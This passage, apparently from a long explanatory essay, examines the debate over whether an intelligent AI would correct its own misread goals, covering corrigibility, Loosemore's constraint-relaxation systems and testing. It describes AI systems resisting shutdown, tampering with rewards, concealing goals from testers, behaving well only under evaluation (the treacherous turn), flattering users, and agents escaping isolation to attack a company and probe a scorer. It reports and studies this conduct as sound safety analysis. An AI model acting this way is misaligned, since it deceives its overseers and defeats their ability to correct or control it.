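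The designers still have to tell the machine what counts as wanting something. Astral Codex Ten says that a lot of heroin would probably do the most to increase the signs of reward in a person's brain. If the designers define preference by that kind of brain activity, more evidence about people will help the machine choose more effective drugs, but it won't correct the definition.

### Correction without value learning

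Carey recommended depending less on the machine's ability to learn what people want. He wanted a small, simple module that detects shutdown commands and overrides everything else. Programmers could check its code rigorously, and it would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. The system would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the same framework, though he did not solve the incentive problem.

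*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two other approaches. Designers can adjust a machine's rewards so that it is indifferent to being shut down, the approach that Carey found fragile, or they can build it to act as if a shutdown will never happen, so that it takes no steps to prevent one. A machine of either kind could be extremely intelligent and know exactly why its designers wanted to shut it down, but whether it resisted would not depend on that knowledge.

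An intelligent machine without such a provision gives the opposite result. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a "no-go" result for machines that simply maximize expected reward. In its setting, a machine that shuts down earns no further reward, while some states that people consider catastrophic still earn a positive reward. The machine can also tamper with its reward, permanently replacing it with a higher one. The machine therefore loses reward by shutting down, and understanding its designers better doesn't change the rewards.

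Step 3 is therefore true of only some machines, even among those that are equally intelligent. Objectors are right that designers can build a machine that uses its understanding of people to correct itself, and the off-switch game describes one. But that machine corrects itself because its designers gave it a goal that refers to what people want and left it suitably uncertain about what they want. If the designers get either part wrong, greater intelligence may only make the machine more confident that it doesn't need to ask people.

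## Whether the dispute was about design rather than intelligence

If equally intelligent machines can respond differently to the same correction, the danger depends on which kind of machine people build. Loosemore had made a version of this point in 2014. He argued that the dopamine drip, the smiley faces and Omohundro's resource-hungry machine seem believable only because the people describing them assume that every future AI will belong to one class, Canonical Logical AI. He claimed that a second class, constraint-relaxation systems, does not share the weaknesses of Canonical Logical AI.

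### A machine built from propositions

The core of a Canonical Logical AI has four ingredients:

- "atoms" of knowledge, each of which represents something in the world
- rules for joining atoms into propositions that describe states of the world
- a degree and a type of truth for each proposition
- functions that derive new propositions from old ones while preserving truth

Loosemore also requires that the atoms not contain active machinery that would make their combinations behave unpredictably. Each atom must also have a clear meaning, so a thing in the world cannot correspond to a cluster of atoms that mean nothing individually. These conditions apply only to the core, so a design still belongs to the class if engineers attach a neural network to process camera images.

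The machine also needs a module that governs its behaviour, which Loosemore calls the motivation and goal management system. It contains a utility function that rates states of the world, machinery that breaks a goal into a sequence of subgoals, and goal statements in the same form as the machine's beliefs. He sees it as an extension of means-ends analysis, a method Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed around 1960. A program using that method compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference and looks for an action that reduces it.

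Suppose the goal is "people are happy" and the machine holds the proposition "a person with high dopamine is happy". The module derives the subgoal of raising everyone's dopamine, then the subgoals of making drips and attaching them. Each step follows from the one before, but the whole plan depends on the proposition about dopamine, which is its only fault.

### A machine built from weak constraints

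In a constraint-relaxation system, an atom may have no clear meaning by itself, and it may contain active machinery. Weak constraints connect it to many other atoms. A weak constraint is a tendency that other constraints can override, such as the tendency for U to follow Q in English words. All the atoms keep adjusting their states at the same time, each to satisfy as many of its constraints as it can. The system has its answer when the adjustments die down.

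Loosemore's example was the Interactive Activation model, an early model of word recognition. Suppose it receives the letters W, O and R, followed by a smudge that could be a K or another R. The units for K and R both become active. The three clear letters activate the unit for the word WORK, which in turn strengthens K, while no word strengthens a second R. The units for K and R also suppress each other, so R weakens as K gains, which lets K gain more. After a few rounds the network settles on WORK, without anyone having written a rule for smudged letters. According to Loosemore, the model did without all the procedural programming that people had thought necessary, and worked better than any procedural program had.

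He expected such a system's motivation to work in the same way. Its values would be spread over a very large number of constraints, and it would rely much less on an "explicit, single-point-of-failure encoding" of goals. If one constraint about happiness were wrong, it would affect the result only a little, and the others would counteract it. The system might compute some utility numbers, but they would not be central.

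Loosemore regards the two classes as the ends of a continuum. A logical program that runs out of time has to cut its search short, so a sensible programmer adds a check for whether the conclusion is plainly stupid given all the other information the program has. Loosemore counts each of these checks as a weak constraint. As engineers add more of them, systems rely on them more, until a constraint-relaxation system relies on them entirely.

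He then counted the systems of each class that work at or near the human level. He found none in the first class and about seven billion in the second, because he counted every human being. He also thought that commitment to the first class was why AI with general, human-like abilities was still in the future after nearly sixty years of research.

The absence of any human-level Canonical Logical AI is a fair point against anyone who claims to know how one would inevitably behave. Loosemore's seven billion examples of constraint-relaxation systems are weaker evidence, because they are people rather than programs. He acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had built a complete constraint-relaxation AI either. If he is right about how brains work, people show that a constraint-relaxation system can be intelligent, but not what an artificial one would value.

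### A small network and a larger one

A network with invented weights can test whether the design itself makes a machine safe. One unit represents the drip plan. It receives input from a "measured pleasure" unit with a weight of +2 and a "consent" unit with a weight of −3. Both input units are fully active, because the drip would raise measured pleasure and people are refusing it. The network adopts the plan if the weighted total is above zero.

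| Weight of "consent" after training | Total for the drip plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | The network rejects the plan |
| −1 | 2 − 1 = +1 | The network adopts the plan |

The two networks have the same design, and both register that people are refusing. They differ only in how heavily training weighted the refusal.

Loosemore could answer that two constraints are not a fair test, since his claim concerns systems with thousands. Suppose that thirty separate constraints replace the one for consent, covering such things as screaming, pleading, lost friendships and abandoned children. Each has a weight of −0.1, so their combined weight is still −3. Suppose that training has a 10% chance of missing any given constraint, which leaves its weight at zero. The plan now gets through only if training misses at least eleven of the thirty.

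| Opposition to the plan | How training errors occur | Chance that the network adopts the plan |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint of −3 | 10% chance of missing it | 1 in 10 |
| Thirty constraints of −0.1 | 10% chance of missing each, independently | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Thirty constraints of −0.1 | 10% chance of missing all of them together | 1 in 10 |

The second row supports Loosemore. Spreading a value over many constraints makes the network about a thousand times safer, even though training is no more reliable. The third row has just as many constraints, but they give no extra protection because a single cause can make them all fail. That cause might be a set of training examples in which everyone who refused a treatment was later glad to have had it.

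A commenter on the 2015 essay identified this assumption. He reasoned that a concept made of many weak constraints goes wrong only if many of them go wrong at once, and he had low confidence that their errors would be uncorrelated. Loosemore replied that such systems have "extreme independence between the constraints", each of which is small, so a badly inconsistent belief can hardly survive. He was describing the systems he had in mind, but gave no evidence that training would make the constraints independent.

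He did not claim to have a proof, and he said that nobody who relies on weak constraints can have mathematical assurances of correct behaviour. Such a system might be far more reliable than any system with a proof, but its builders might never be able to show it. He borrowed a phrase from a lecture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning", and said that these systems should not work as well as they do. This attitude is reasonable towards a program that reads smudged words, because people can count its mistakes and retrain it, but it is harder to accept for a machine that nobody could stop.

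### The challenge to name a failure

Loosemore thought the proponents' scenarios all involved a machine that could not use a massive array of contextual constraints when it evaluated its plans. He proposed a machine that always used them, and challenged Yudkowsky and his allies to come up with "ANY kind of failure mode that could get through".

A commenter offered four:

1. The machine does nothing useful, because no plan satisfies every constraint.
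2. It weighs the constraints wrongly and sterilizes everyone, as people who believe in voluntary human extinction might want.
3. It weighs them correctly, by some standard, and sterilizes everyone with below-average intelligence or a genetic abnormality that could burden their children, which turns out to include the whole species.
4. It rewrites the minds of everyone with a minority ethical view, so that nobody disagrees any more.

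Loosemore called the first an elementary error, because a system of weak constraints never needs to satisfy all of them. He said the second would require thousands of constraints to fail independently and at the same time. For the third and fourth, he complained that the commenter had not explained what happened to all the constraints against forced sterilization and against tampering with people's minds.

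The commenter answered that those constraints still applied but others had outweighed them. Very intelligent people have argued for each of these policies, so a mind can know the usual objections and still reach such a conclusion. The commenter also guessed that fewer than 70% of people would agree without reservation on any given position, so the machine would violate a great many constraints whatever it did.

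Loosemore replied that this confused disagreement between people with constraints inside one mind. When someone looks at a scene, a thousand clues constrain the interpretation, and the mind settles on one that fits nearly all of them. If even one element strongly violates a constraint, the person quickly notices it. He expected a machine to notice the violence of the drip plan in the same way.

The comparison with vision is limited because real objects produce the clues in a scene, and a viewer who misinterprets them will eventually bump into something, such as a chair. A machine's opinions about sterilization can be consistent with one another and still horrify the people affected, and the machine may never meet a comparable obstacle.

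The simplest relaxation networks show that internal agreement is not enough to determine an answer. Suppose each unit *s* is +1 or −1, and the network settles by increasing its agreement, the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ over all pairs of linked units, where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the link. If every unit changes sign, each product *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ stays the same, so the opposite answer has the same agreement. Something outside the network has to favour one answer, such as the ink on a page or the examples that people chose for training.

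The commenter asked where that guidance would come from. Before anyone can train the system, they have to decide what to train it to do, and people disagree about that. Loosemore thought researchers had solved this kind of problem many times, since neural networks routinely find the weights that turn a given input into the correct output. The commenter objected that this works in limited, well-understood areas with comprehensive examples. The objection still applies to the harder ethical questions, but it is weaker for the drip, because designers could easily find people to say they don't want it.

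### Whether the machine's concepts would match

The commenter who doubted that the constraints were independent also worried that a machine's concepts might agree with people's on every familiar case and differ on an unfamiliar one. Loosemore illustrated the worry with an imaginary language in which translators find a verb that seems to mean "cook", because speakers use it for preparing rice, bread and meat and for brewing tea. The translators then discover that speakers also use it for carving initials on a tree and smashing someone's head with a rock, and that they insist it is one concept.

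Loosemore thought this could not happen between two systems that build their concepts from large clusters of weak constraints. He argued that if two of their concepts nearly overlap, the systems can form further concepts that translate between them, and no disastrous exception will turn up later. A few unusual constraints could not make a large difference, he said, just as the effect of a group of molecules in a gas shrinks towards zero as the group gets smaller. He therefore expected intelligent systems of this kind to converge on the same concepts. When another commenter asked for the mathematics, Loosemore said he was still working on the proof.

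The first commenter found this useful and thought much of their disagreement was about how far different learning systems converge. He preferred to plan for the pessimistic case, because the theory he trusted gave no guarantee about situations unlike the training examples. But he suggested testing a system through a series of changes in its surroundings. If its concepts held up each time, people would have some reason to trust it with the next change.

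He also questioned whether the two classes were as different as Loosemore claimed. Engineers can build a network of soft constraints that includes a unit for the machine's own action and a constraint that favours good outcomes. He thought that, with some adjustment, this would not differ much from a machine with a model of the world and a utility function. The small network above is an example, since its total of 2 − 3 amounts to a utility score with two terms.

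A third participant suggested having the machine choose at random from a range of probably good actions instead of taking the one with the highest score. That would make it less likely to choose an action that scores highest because of a scoring error, as the drip does. But engineers could build either kind of machine this way, so it isn't an advantage of weak constraints as such.

### Seven billion examples, some of them dangerous

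A critic in the 2015 comments wrote that Loosemore had modelled his machine on "the single most dangerous brain on the planet" and had offered this as proof that it was safe. Another pointed out that some of the world's seven billion people will kill a person for getting in their way, or for fun. Loosemore replied to the first critic by complaining that he kept misrepresenting the paper, but did not address the point about brains.

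Loosemore gave a better answer elsewhere in the discussion, when someone remarked that every computer system so far was a psychopath, in the sense of lacking human empathy. He replied that by this definition cans of beans and screwdrivers are psychopaths too, because nobody designed them to have empathy. He compared leaving empathy out of an AI to designing a bridge without trying to use materials that can bear a person's weight. He was concerned with scenarios in which designers do their best to give the machine good motives and it turns on people anyway.

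This answer makes Loosemore's position more plausible, but it also means that safety depends partly on something other than the architecture. If he is right about brains, a violent person and a gentle one both have brains that work by weak constraints, so the difference between them must lie in what the constraints are. When a commenter asked what would happen if designers got the friendliness only 90% right, Loosemore replied that everything depends on the details of the motivation system. He felt that beyond a certain point the system would stabilize itself by understanding its own limitations and trying to correct them, though he admitted that he had not explained this in enough detail.

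Loosemore's checking code raises a related difficulty. He said that it would always make the final decision on a plan, and in the comments he had it veto any plan to which even one person objected. A commenter thought that one spiteful person could then block everything, and that the arrangement would be worse than a homeowners' association. A rule that is always final is also a strong constraint, which makes it the kind of single point of failure Loosemore wanted to avoid. If he makes it one weak constraint among thousands, the others can override it. The veto would still have to be firm even if, as he might reply, thousands of constraints decided what counts as an objection.

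### What counts as intelligence

The two sides also measured intelligence differently. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In the formal version of their definition, an agent receives rewards in every environment that a computer could simulate, and its score is a weighted sum of its expected rewards, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Because the environment supplies the reward, the measure rates how well the agent gets it, not whether it was worth getting. A machine that carried out the drip plan brilliantly would not lose points for the plan itself.

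Loosemore called this definition a sleight of hand. He thought any definition of intelligence should begin with what seven billion people already do, and that Legg and Hutter were trying to "legislate away" the ordinary meaning of the word. In his view, scientists should replace an everyday definition with a stricter one only if it clarifies the original. He argued that this definition failed to do so and only let people apply the word "intelligent" to a relentless optimizer with a contradiction at its core, the doctrine of logical infallibility.

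He is right that the everyday word covers more. People call someone intelligent partly for good judgment, which includes noticing when a goal has stopped making sense. But Legg and Hutter's definition lets people ask how capable a machine is without first agreeing about its goals. A machine that can outmanoeuvre every government is dangerous whichever definition we use.

A commenter tried to avoid the problem by distinguishing two terms. A "superclever" system is extremely good at solving problems, and a "superwise" one also understands what its makers meant and acts on it. Everyone could then agree that the machine with the drip was not superwise, and discuss whether people were likely to build something superclever without the wisdom. Loosemore did not mind which word people used. He wrote that a machine whose plans massively contradicted what it knew about its own goals could not impose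 its will on a paper bag, because it might set out to make a move in a postal chess game and take the baby to the compost heap instead.

Critics accused Loosemore of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. In the standard example, a man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he hears of a Scotsman who does, he replies that no *true* Scotsman would, so no evidence can count against his claim. On this reading, Loosemore had redefined "superintelligence" as something too smart to put people on a drip, and was saying that no true superintelligence would do it.

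Loosemore answered with a story about a sea slug. One person claims that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, and another says that no true sea slug would have done so. The second person has good reasons for saying this, and so commits no fallacy. Sea slugs are too small to get round a leg, and their mouths are too soft to bite through bone. Loosemore believed he had equally good reasons to say that a machine so bad at handling context could not be a superintelligence.

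This is a good reply to the charge of fallacy, because evidence about how a kind of thing works can support a claim about what it can do. But nobody has examined a superintelligence the way biologists have examined sea slugs. Loosemore's main evidence was the supposed contradiction inside the machine, but a machine with a fixed goal need not contain one. The chess example suggests another argument, that such a machine would blunder too often to become powerful. That argument depends on what happens during the machine's development.

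### How much depends on design

One commenter thought the two sides misunderstood each other because each found its own assumptions about design too obvious to state. Proponents pictured a machine with a separate goal system, so that what it learned about human happiness would somehow have to get into the goal. Loosemore pictured a single integrated system and wondered what could keep such an enormous contradiction confined to one part of it. Another participant similarly said that there may be little risk if the same software both understands human values and carries out plans, but that there is a risk if different software does each job.

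The first commenter concluded that if goals nobody can update are dangerous, the simplest course is not to build machines that have them. A critic replied that changing the architecture would not help, since there are infinitely more wrong answers than right ones. The first commenter answered that many kinds of wrong answer are completely harmless, such as when a program crashes or prints an endless string of ones.

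Much of the dispute over step 3 is therefore about design. But Loosemore also claimed that Canonical Logical AI was too inflexible ever to reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, the machine in the proponents' scenarios could never exist. Proponents can answer that their argument needs a machine that plans well and has a goal that its knowledge of people does not correct. Engineers might build such a machine in more than one way, and it would not have to be made of logical propositions. In Yudkowsky's own example, a neural network classified the smiles.

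Today's large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, fit neither class exactly.

| Assumption | Class | Whether language-model systems share it |
|---|---|---|
| Each atom of knowledge has a clear meaning | Canonical Logical AI | No. A concept is usually spread over many numbers, each of which may contribute to many concepts |
| The system breaks explicit goals into subgoals | Canonical Logical AI | Often, when people use a model as an agent and give it a task in words |
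| The system chooses by consulting a utility function | Canonical Logical AI | Generally no, though training usually involves a numerical score |
| Context affects every conclusion | Constraint relaxation | Largely yes, within the amount of text the model can take in |
| The parts adjust to one another until they settle | Constraint relaxation | Mostly no. A typical model passes its input through a fixed series of layers for each piece of text it produces |

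On the whole, the systems that came to handle ordinary language well favour Loosemore's prediction about what would work. They were not built from tidy propositions, and their flexibility resembles what he expected from weak constraints. But developers also train many of them by reinforcement learning, which Loosemore dismissed in 2015 as "just a disaster" when a commenter relied on it to explain how concepts form.

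Reinforcement learning brings a single number back into the design, because it adjusts many of the model's weights to raise one score. If the people or programs that assign the score tend to rate flattering answers above accurate ones, that bias affects all of those weights together, as in the third row of the table with thirty constraints. An objector can reply that the model has already learned a great deal from people's writing about what they want, independently of the score. That knowledge may well keep the model away from anything as crude as the drip. But a distributed design does not guarantee that the constraints are independent, because that depends on how the model was trained.

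## Whether misread goals would be caught while systems are weak

Training can leave a system with tendencies its designers never intended, but they can find out what those are by running the system and watching what it does. Step 4 of the objection is that a system that grossly misread what people want would show it while it was weak, and its designers would catch the misreadings. Bensinger's timing argument doesn't settle this, because it concerns what people can write at the start rather than what they can repair afterwards.

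### Mistakes throughout development

In his 2012 article, Loosemore argued that a machine so confused throughout its development that it took "maximize human pleasure" as an order for dopamine drips "would never have become powerful in the first place". He repeated the point in 2015. If a machine ignores an enormous inconsistency in its dopamine plan, he argued, nobody has a reason to think it did so only once. He thought it more likely that the machine had behaved this way for its "entire childhood", and asked how it could then have become superintelligent.

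One argument is that the machine's blunders would stop it from learning and planning well enough to gain power, even if nobody intervened. The other is that people would notice the blunders and repair or scrap the machine. The second argument can apply even when the first does not, because a competent machine could still do things its owners would not tolerate.

The argument that the machine would fail unaided works only if misjudging what people want goes along with being bad at everything else. In a 2013 comment, Loosemore complained that proponents assumed their machine was wildly incoherent about the drip but brilliant at everything else, including outwitting people who tried to unplug it. He thought they had to show that this was possible. The example of the machine that counts smiles partly shows that it is, since wanting smiles would not make a machine bad at chemistry. Loosemore's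 argument works against a machine with broken reasoning, such as the one that takes a flamethrower to the strawberries it is supposed to pick, but with the smile counter he has to rely on people noticing the problem.

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wrote many critical posts about AI risk arguments, reasoned from the history of ordinary software. In the comments on Bensinger's essay, he set out a progression:

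1. Present software is better than earlier software at understanding and doing what people mean.
2. Future software will be better than present software at both.
3. The software after that will be better still.
4. (He left this stage blank.)
5. Software is superhumanly good at understanding what people mean, but catastrophically worse than all earlier software at doing it.

Kruel asked proponents what happens between the third stage and the fifth.

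He also thought that designers could build a superhuman machine only by getting a great many things right. He expected mistakes to have mostly chaotic effects, so a badly designed machine would be useless rather than brilliant at pursuing the wrong goal. His example was a machine that has to produce a chair. Unless it knows the size and material, or how to choose them, it faces infinitely many possible chairs and will either do nothing or never finish deciding. Kruel concluded that almost all the dangerous machines people built would be ones that somebody had deliberately made dangerous.

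This is a good argument about a machine with a vague goal, but a wrong goal can be as precise as the right one. If the goal is to make the cheapest object that passes a certain test for chairs, the machine has no trouble choosing, and it may choose something that nobody can sit on.

Bensinger answered that Kruel was treating "working as intended" as all or nothing. He argued that every device that has failed to do so still had some of the properties its makers intended. He expected small errors to ruin a machine's friendliness much more easily than its intelligence.

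Another commenter replied that every improvement in software takes a huge amount of human development and testing before it works the way people want. Kruel could have accepted this, since his argument relied on that testing. A remark about advertising was a bigger problem for his argument. Someone wondered whether a program that works out what people want might grow out of advertising services, which profit from modelling their users, and noted that "want" would then mean something like "will click on and hopefully buy". Such a program could improve for years and pass every test its owners set, because they would have no reason to test whether people were glad they had bought what it sold them.

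### The sweater and the reward button

A more detailed case for testing, from the same discussion, began with a machine asked to knit a sweater. The machine might save yarn by making the sweater tiny, which would satisfy the literal instruction, and its owner would scold it. Later the owner might ask for a house, and the machine would learn to show a plan before building. By the time anybody asked it to make humanity happy, a long history of corrections would have taught it to ask what they meant, show them its plans and request permission for anything they might dislike. The commenter argued that a machine likely to get happiness wrong would also have got sweaters and houses wrong, so its makers would have discarded it long before.

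According to the reply, the machine would indeed behave this way, but for a different reason. It might have learned to avoid whatever makes its owners type "Bad AI!". It can only do this by asking questions and obeying the answers while it is weak, but it can prevent them from typing once it is powerful.

A comment near the top of the discussion made this a general warning about designs that seem to work while the machine is in "subhuman mode". The example was a button that people press to reward a machine for acting morally:

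- While the machine can't outwit people, the button works well, because the machine has to please them to get its reward.
- As the machine approaches human ability, it gains a motive to tell them that the button has made it moral, just as their theory predicted.
- When it is superintelligent, it turns all available matter into circuits for the reward button.

The commenter was especially worried about designers who aren't troubled by having to correct their machine's "mistakes" now and then. Each correction fixes what they saw, but it also gives the machine a reason to hide how far its goal differs from theirs.

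Yudkowsky described the same pattern in 2008, in a passage that Loosemore quotes. In it, a machine that values smiles "appears to work fine during development" and causes a catastrophe only after it becomes smarter than its programmers.

Some commenters doubted that the reward button would produce a machine that wanted the button. One described a machine that writes on a blackboard with a robotic arm. People press the button to reward it for writing prime numbers. The machine learns a model of chalk, written digits and what makes a number prime, and uses that model to choose its actions. If it pressed the button itself, no primes would appear on the board, so it has no reason to do so. It might even write a message asking people not to push its arm against the button, because the reward could retrain it to want something else.

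Another participant thought that if the learning process kept running and the machine found out about the button, it would learn that pressing the button was easier than doing arithmetic. Neither participant could have settled the disagreement by looking at the blackboard, because it would be covered in primes either way.

The commenter who gave the sweater example hoped that the machine would get stuck on its first idea of what its reward was. If that idea was "doing what humans want", the machine would reject any thought of bypassing humans, even as it became smarter. That would be an excellent result. But a machine could get stuck just as firmly on "making people smile". Both machines would knit sweaters that fit, so people couldn't tell from the sweaters which goal a machine had.

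Another argument was that a machine obsessed with its reward would destroy itself. It could get the same reward by altering the circuit behind its reward button, then the memory that the circuit controls, and would continue until it had wrecked the hardware it used for thinking. One reply was that the machine would first need to protect the hardware from decay and from people. If that reply is wrong, designers would at least find the fault early, when a weak machine ruined itself in the laboratory.

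### Visible, latent and concealed errors

The examples so far involve errors that tests do not detect equally well.

| Error | What testers see while the system is weak | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The system does the wrong thing | It knits a tiny sweater, or recommends a permanent drip to someone who wants cheering up |
| Latent | Nothing wrong, because the system can't yet do the harmful thing | It counts smiles, and tells jokes because it has no means of paralysing faces |
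| Concealed | Nothing wrong, because the system hides what it would do | It wants to put everyone on drips, and tells its designers that it respects their wishes |

Loosemore and Kruel argue convincingly that companies would catch visible errors. A company that sells household robots would notice if they were attaching customers to intravenous drips, even if it had no theory of human values. Pinker's later remark about people giving control to an untested machine appeals to the same common sense.

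A latent error involves no deceit. The smile counter tells jokes because they are the best way it has to produce smiles, and its designers may sincerely report that it has made thousands of people laugh without harming anyone. The entry *context disaster* explains the limits of such a record by comparing it to draws from a barrel. Random draws from Barrel A can provide a statistical guarantee about later draws from Barrel A, provided that all the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. For example, someone who draws 1,000 balls, returning each one, and finds none black can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the balls in Barrel A are black, but this guarantee doesn't extend to Barrel B.

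The draws may still be informative about Barrel B if the two barrels are similar, as *context disaster* also points out. The dispute is therefore about how similar a weak system is to the strong one it becomes. A critic in a later discussion remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that an abstract argument about a change of context can't show that this particular change is dangerous. Proponents do need a reason to expect trouble, and the one they give is that greater ability provides new options. Moving a machine to Australia doesn't give it new ways to do its job, but a smile counter that learns neurosurgery has a new way of producing smiles, and if it always takes the option with the highest score, it will abandon the jokes.

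Designers can also search for latent errors before the system acquires new powers. They can ask it what it would do if it could operate on people's faces, or put it in a simulation where it can. A smile counter that had not learned to hide anything would reveal that it would alter faces to produce smiles, early enough for them to correct the error. This works only if somebody thinks of the right question and the system is already clever enough to work out the answer.

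Loosemore was impatient with the suggestion that designers might not take such precautions. The scenarios he was attacking assume that engineers do their best, so he thought it would be a "bait-and-switch" to reply that programmers might not implement his proposed fix. A commenter agreed that people could probably prevent any particular disaster in these stories. But the stories were only illustrations, and the commenter doubted that people could guard against every possible failure by trying to think of exotic ones.

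### The treacherous turn

Bostrom calls the most serious kind of concealment the treacherous turn. A system behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or change it, and stops once it is strong enough that they can't.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines decades in which AI systems gradually take over the running of trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. There are some accidents, and investigators find that the systems made errors of judgment. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. People come to believe that smarter AI is safer, which is true of all the systems they have seen so far. Kruel's first three stages describe much the same history. Bostrom wasn't replying to Kruel, but his treacherous turn is an answer to the question about the missing stage. In his story, the system gets better at doing what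 people mean for as long as it needs their approval.

Another of Bostrom's examples, close to the dopamine drip, is a system whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in ways the sponsor would like, such as giving helpful answers and making money, so the sponsor grows more pleased as the system becomes more capable. Then it realizes that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already too strong for anyone to stop, it implants them. If people could still stop it, it may hide the plan until they can't.

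The error in this example is latent at first, and the system starts concealing it once it thinks of the electrodes. To do this, the system only needs to understand that its sponsor would object and could still interfere, so it can happen even if nobody designed the system to deceive.

Good behaviour in tests does little to rule out a concealed error in a system's goal. Suppose that before testing a system, its designers think there is an 80% chance that it has the goal they intended, a 10% chance that it has a visible error and a 10% chance that it has a concealed one. The system then passes every test. If the tests would have caught a visible error but not a concealed one, the chance of a concealed error is now about 11%, and the chance that the system has the intended goal is about 89%.

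| | Before the tests | Chance of passing | After it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 80% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Visible error | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Concealed error | 10% | 99% | 11.1% |

The tests almost rule out a visible error, and with that alternative nearly gone, a concealed error becomes slightly more likely than before. Running more tests of the same kind would hardly change that probability. The designers need tests that a system with a concealed error is less likely to pass, perhaps because they examine its internal workings or because it can't tell that they are tests.

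Kruel argued that an early AI would not be intelligent enough to hide a plan for world domination. He also argued that its drives to acquire power and resist interference would disrupt the work its creators wanted before it could deceive or overpower them, so they would notice in time. A treacherous turn needs a system that cares about what happens after the tests, knows that people are watching it, expects to benefit from concealment and makes no mistakes. It would be surprising if all these traits appeared at once. If they develop gradually, there should be a period when systems try to deceive people but do it badly.

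Catching a weak system in a lie would be a valuable warning, but designers would have to respond to it well. Penalizing every lie they catch may make the system honest or make it better at lying, and the next test could give the same results either way. If designers never catch a lie, they can't be sure whether their systems have yet to start lying or already lie too well to be caught.

A slow transition to general AI might leave years to see the clumsy attempts, but a rapid one might leave no time. Kruel wrote that he would fully agree with the proponents about the risk if he accepted a sudden transition from narrow AI to a seed AI that could make itself superhumanly powerful in a very short time. He rejected that idea because he did not believe such a seed AI was possible. He also expected people to be part of any transition to general AI.

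The treacherous turn also creates a difficulty for objectors who want to keep all four steps. Steps 1 and 2 give a strong system an excellent understanding of what its designers want, so it would also know what they hope to see in a test. A system that believed people wanted the drip would have no reason to hide its plan and would probably offer it to them. Step 4 is therefore strongest against a literal misreading and much weaker against Bensinger's machine, which knows what people want but has a different goal.

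### A count of twenty defects

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new system has 20 defects in its goals. Testers can see 18 of them at low capability but can't see the other two, one of which is latent and one concealed. The designers' tests catch 95% of the visible defects, or 17.1 on average, and the designers repair all the defects they catch. They then make the system far more capable in a single leap.

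On average, 0.9 visible defects remain, along with the two hidden ones. The table compares this result with the results of better tests and of a more gradual increase in capability. In the gradual case, the latent defect appears at an intermediate stage, when people can still correct the system, and the tests have a 95% chance of catching it.

| Development | Visible defects left | Latent defects left | Concealed defects left | Total |
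|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests catch 95%, single leap | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Tests catch 99%, single leap | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 2.18 |
| Tests catch 100%, single leap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tests catch 95%, gradual increase | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.95 |

Perfect tests at low capability remove only the 0.9. Moving gradually with the imperfect tests works slightly better, because it gives designers a chance to catch the latent defect. So Kruel's belief in a gradual transition supports step 4 more than his confidence in software testing does.

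An objector can correctly reply that nobody has counted the hidden defects, and that including two in the example assumes what proponents need to prove. If a system had no hidden defects, good testing would be enough. But the example does show that finding and fixing 17 defects is no evidence that hidden ones are absent. Proponents would add that the remaining defects aren't equally serious, because the 0.9 will probably turn up in ordinary use, when people can still fix it, while the concealed defect appears when the system judges that people can no longer fix it.

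### Two cases from 2025

Loosemore and Kruel could not point to any system that talked fluently or worked for hours without supervision. Developers now have such systems and have caught some of their faults early and others late.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Nothing suggests that the model had misread an instruction. OpenAI said that the training had given weight to users' approval of individual answers, and people often approve of flattery. Before release, some of the people who tried the model at OpenAI felt that something was slightly off, but the company's tests didn't catch the fault. Users noticed it within days.

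Kruel could fairly count this as a success for ordinary software development, since people saw a bad product and its maker replaced it. But the repair came after release and depended on the model being unable to prevent it. People might not have those same few days to fix an equally obvious fault in a far stronger system.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied how a model's awareness of being tested can distort the results. This evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run, and models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test than when they didn't. This behaviour isn't a misreading of a goal, and a model that recognises a test need not be plotting anything. It may simply answer more carefully, as a student might in an exam.

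It does weaken the assumption that a model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere, and a treacherous turn depends partly on that assumption being false. But the researchers found it while they could still read much of the models' reasoning, and the special training they tried greatly reduced covert actions but did not eliminate them. Whether they could do the same with a far stronger system depends partly on whether its reasoning stays readable. If evaluation awareness keeps rising, a falling rate of bad behaviour will also become harder to interpret, because the model may be behaving better in general or only when it notices a test.

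The third case caused real harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

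People could probably work out what a weak system had done and repair the damage. A far stronger system might leave less evidence or do something nobody could reverse.

OpenAI caught another fault before release. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized. The report doesn't establish whether the model misjudged the limits, which would be a misreading, or recognized them and went beyond them anyway.

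## Whether the two sides answered each other, 2012 to 2015

A system that misjudges the limits of its task has made a different kind of mistake from one that recognizes the limits and ignores them, but people often describe both as misreading what was wanted. This caused trouble between Loosemore and his opponents, because "misreading" can mean at least four things:

- Ignorance: the machine doesn't know what its designers meant.
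- Literalness: the machine follows the words of an instruction and ignores what the speaker took for granted.
- A wrong goal: the designers built in a specified goal that differs from the one they intended.
- Disregard: the machine knows what they meant and does something else.

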